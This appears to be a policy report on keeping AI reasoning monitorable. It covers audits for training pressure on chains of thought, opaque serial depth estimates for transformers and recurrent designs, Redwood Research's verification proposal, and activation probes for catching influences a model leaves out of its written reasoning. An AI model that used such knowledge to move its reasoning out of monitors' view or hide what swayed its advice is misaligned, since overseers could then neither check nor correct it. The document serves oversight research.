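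The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It says other considerations may override this, since rewarding good reasoning steps might make models safer. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it applied no significant direct pressure of this kind to Astra. Yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why. Avoiding direct pressure may therefore not be enough to keep the reasoning informative.

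An outside auditor with access to the training system could check for direct pressure on the chain of thought. The auditor would draw training runs at random, replace each chain of thought with a blank, and rerun the program that awarded the points. If the points change, that program was using the reasoning. If 1% of runs used such a program, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor would also have to confirm that the program is the one the developer actually used. METR's planned study of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning would be a good opportunity for this test.

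To detect indirect pressure, which blanking the text would not reveal, the auditor could run the monitorability tests on saved copies of the model from several stages of training and see when the scores fell. The developer would also need to disclose any earlier training rounds it abandoned because of what a monitor found.

### Opaque serial depth

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers and never writes as text. Some newer designs allow much more of it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring how much a design allows by its opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest series of calculations the model can perform between one readable point and the next. Calculations that run in parallel count only once, because the measure concerns how many steps depend on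 earlier ones.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which takes 4 steps in total. The output multiplies and adds its four inputs in the same way but doesn't apply the function, so it takes 3 steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

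Suppose the network runs ten times, each time using its previous output as input. The depth stays at 9 if each output is a readable word, but rises to 90 if the network passes raw numbers instead. By this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open model, at 11,662 at most.

A model's estimated depth depends on which points in its computation count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that writes a passage by refining it over several rounds. The model's estimated depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can't read the information passed between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

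Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific rule. A point counts as readable only if the model learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people understand. The developer also must not have added outputs without a meaning people understand, or changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data. An evaluator can therefore calculate opaque serial depth before training begins. But a chain of thought that becomes gibberish during training still counts as readable, so low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

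For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. If the same model instead passed its raw internal state from one step to the next for 2,000 steps, the depth would be about 9.8 million. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by their measure.

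### Whether Astra's design is to blame

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that part of Astra's network uses recurrent depth. A block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes the next token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*). Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessor.

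Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that repeating layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before each token, as a larger model does. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and links this control to the model's greater ability to work without a chain of thought.

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that general ability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. The paper would have expected Astra to manage 5- to 9-minute mathematics problems without written reasoning, but Astra managed 30.9-minute ones. Contamination of the test could account for some of the difference. OpenAI could help settle the question by training smaller models with and without the repeated layers on the same data, then letting outsiders compare how easy they are to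 monitor.

MBaert argues that Astra's results show that depth is a poor proxy for what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. That seems right when comparing models of similar depth, because they may differ greatly in how well they use their layers. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their own definition. Depth is still useful for spotting designs that permit thousands of times more hidden reasoning, such as the 2,000-step example.

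### Redwood Research's proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked developers to report the approximate depth of their models. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Developers would also disclose whether their agents can exchange or store raw internal states, because depth may not reflect all of this hidden communication.

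An outside evaluator would verify the reports without needing to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that it might be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the evaluator. The evaluator could ask several engineers separately how many times each layer runs and what passes from one token to the next without becoming text. To lie, the developer would have to coordinate their answers. Interviews are weaker evidence than inspecting the design, particularly if employees fear being fired for speaking openly. If the developer published a salted hash of the design, a court could check the employees' account later.

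Ideally, the reported figure would be a multiple of an open model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues explain that analysts can often lower an estimate by finding a shorter way to arrange the same calculations, so the estimates for both models should use the same method and effort. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 doesn't meet this standard because GPT-4's design is secret, so outsiders can't turn the multiple into a number.

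Under the proposal, developers would report depth, and would also test monitorability directly and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check the developers' account, run their own experiments and publish their findings. Redwood Research suggests a review every six months, and perhaps another whenever a new design greatly increases depth. The extra reviews are important because models change quickly. Astra came out only about three months after METR evaluated Sol.

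Each developer would also publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would justify using them, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Korbak and colleagues had already asked developers to report monitorability and document such decisions. This proposal mainly adds outside verification, so that a rival or regulator could rely on more than a chief scientist's social media post.

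### Trade secrets and performance

Redwood Research concedes that its proposal would require developers to share some intellectual property. A depth figure alone would reveal little, because twice the depth could mean twice as many layers or the same layers run twice, and a rival would learn nothing about the weights or training data. Redwood also proposes reporting what share of research goes into recurrent designs, which would reveal more about a company's plans. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to report confidentially to the evaluator and publish only a range.

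Developers may also favor latent reasoning for its secrecy. Kahn notes that a rival can't copy reasoning that a model never writes. This argument is weak for OpenAI, which already withholds the raw reasoning text from customers.

Performance is a stronger objection. Kahn reports studies in which models with repeated layers matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer that avoided the technique might have to charge more than its rivals or offer a weaker model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends designs that need written reasoning, but only "all else equal", and that condition isn't met when the alternative saves this much computing power.

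Several critics worried more about the example Astra set than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki had said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about Astra's design later. Redwood's proposal would let companies see whether their rivals were limiting their use of recurrent designs, which any agreement to limit them would require. It would not prohibit these designs, so the commercial pressure to use them would remain.

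### Reading internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text. They exist even when the model writes nothing about what influenced it, so they could provide evidence about the 390 silent cases. The simplest tool is a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The *h* values are the activations from one layer. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples with known answers, such as runs in which a commission did or did not change the model's recommendation. A high score on a new run suggests that the same influence was present.

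A probe may detect a representation of the commission that had no effect on the model's recommendation. Researchers can test this by altering the activations the probe uses and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Developers also have to avoid training the model to get good results from the probe, because the model might learn to represent the same influence in a form the probe misses.

Newer methods, such as the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in May 2026, translate a model's internal activations into written explanations. Sheffield and colleagues wouldn't count such text as readable reasoning if developers had strongly optimised it to encode activations, because ordinary words might then carry meanings that people can't recover. The explanations can still be useful leads, but somebody has to test them.

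In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum judged that methods for interpreting a model's internals did not yet give as much insight as its chain of thought. After Astra's results, OpenAI said it was investigating alternatives, including monitoring based on activations.

To repeat a developer's findings, an outsider would need the model's weights, the probe and its threshold, the labelled examples, and the records under test. Anyone can do this with an open model, but for a private model the outsider could work on the developer's premises or have a sealed machine run the probe and release only a count. The developer wouldn't need to store activations, because running a saved record through the model again reproduces them closely enough for most probes. Storing one layer's activations, at 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, would take about 16 terabytes for the month's 1,000,000 chains of thought.

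Probes also give false alarms. With the error rates assumed earlier for the grader, a probe would flag about 1,360 records, some 1,000 of them wrongly. People reading those records could find the explicit plans, but they couldn't use the text to tell the silent cases from the false alarms. The auditor could instead rerun each flagged conversation 100 times with the commission in the prompt and 100 times without it. The reruns would produce about 540 million tokens of reasoning and cost roughly $1,100 at the earlier assumed price of $2 per million. If the model recommended the bank much less often without the commission, the auditor would have good evidence that the commission influenced the advice, whatever reason appeared in the chain of thought.
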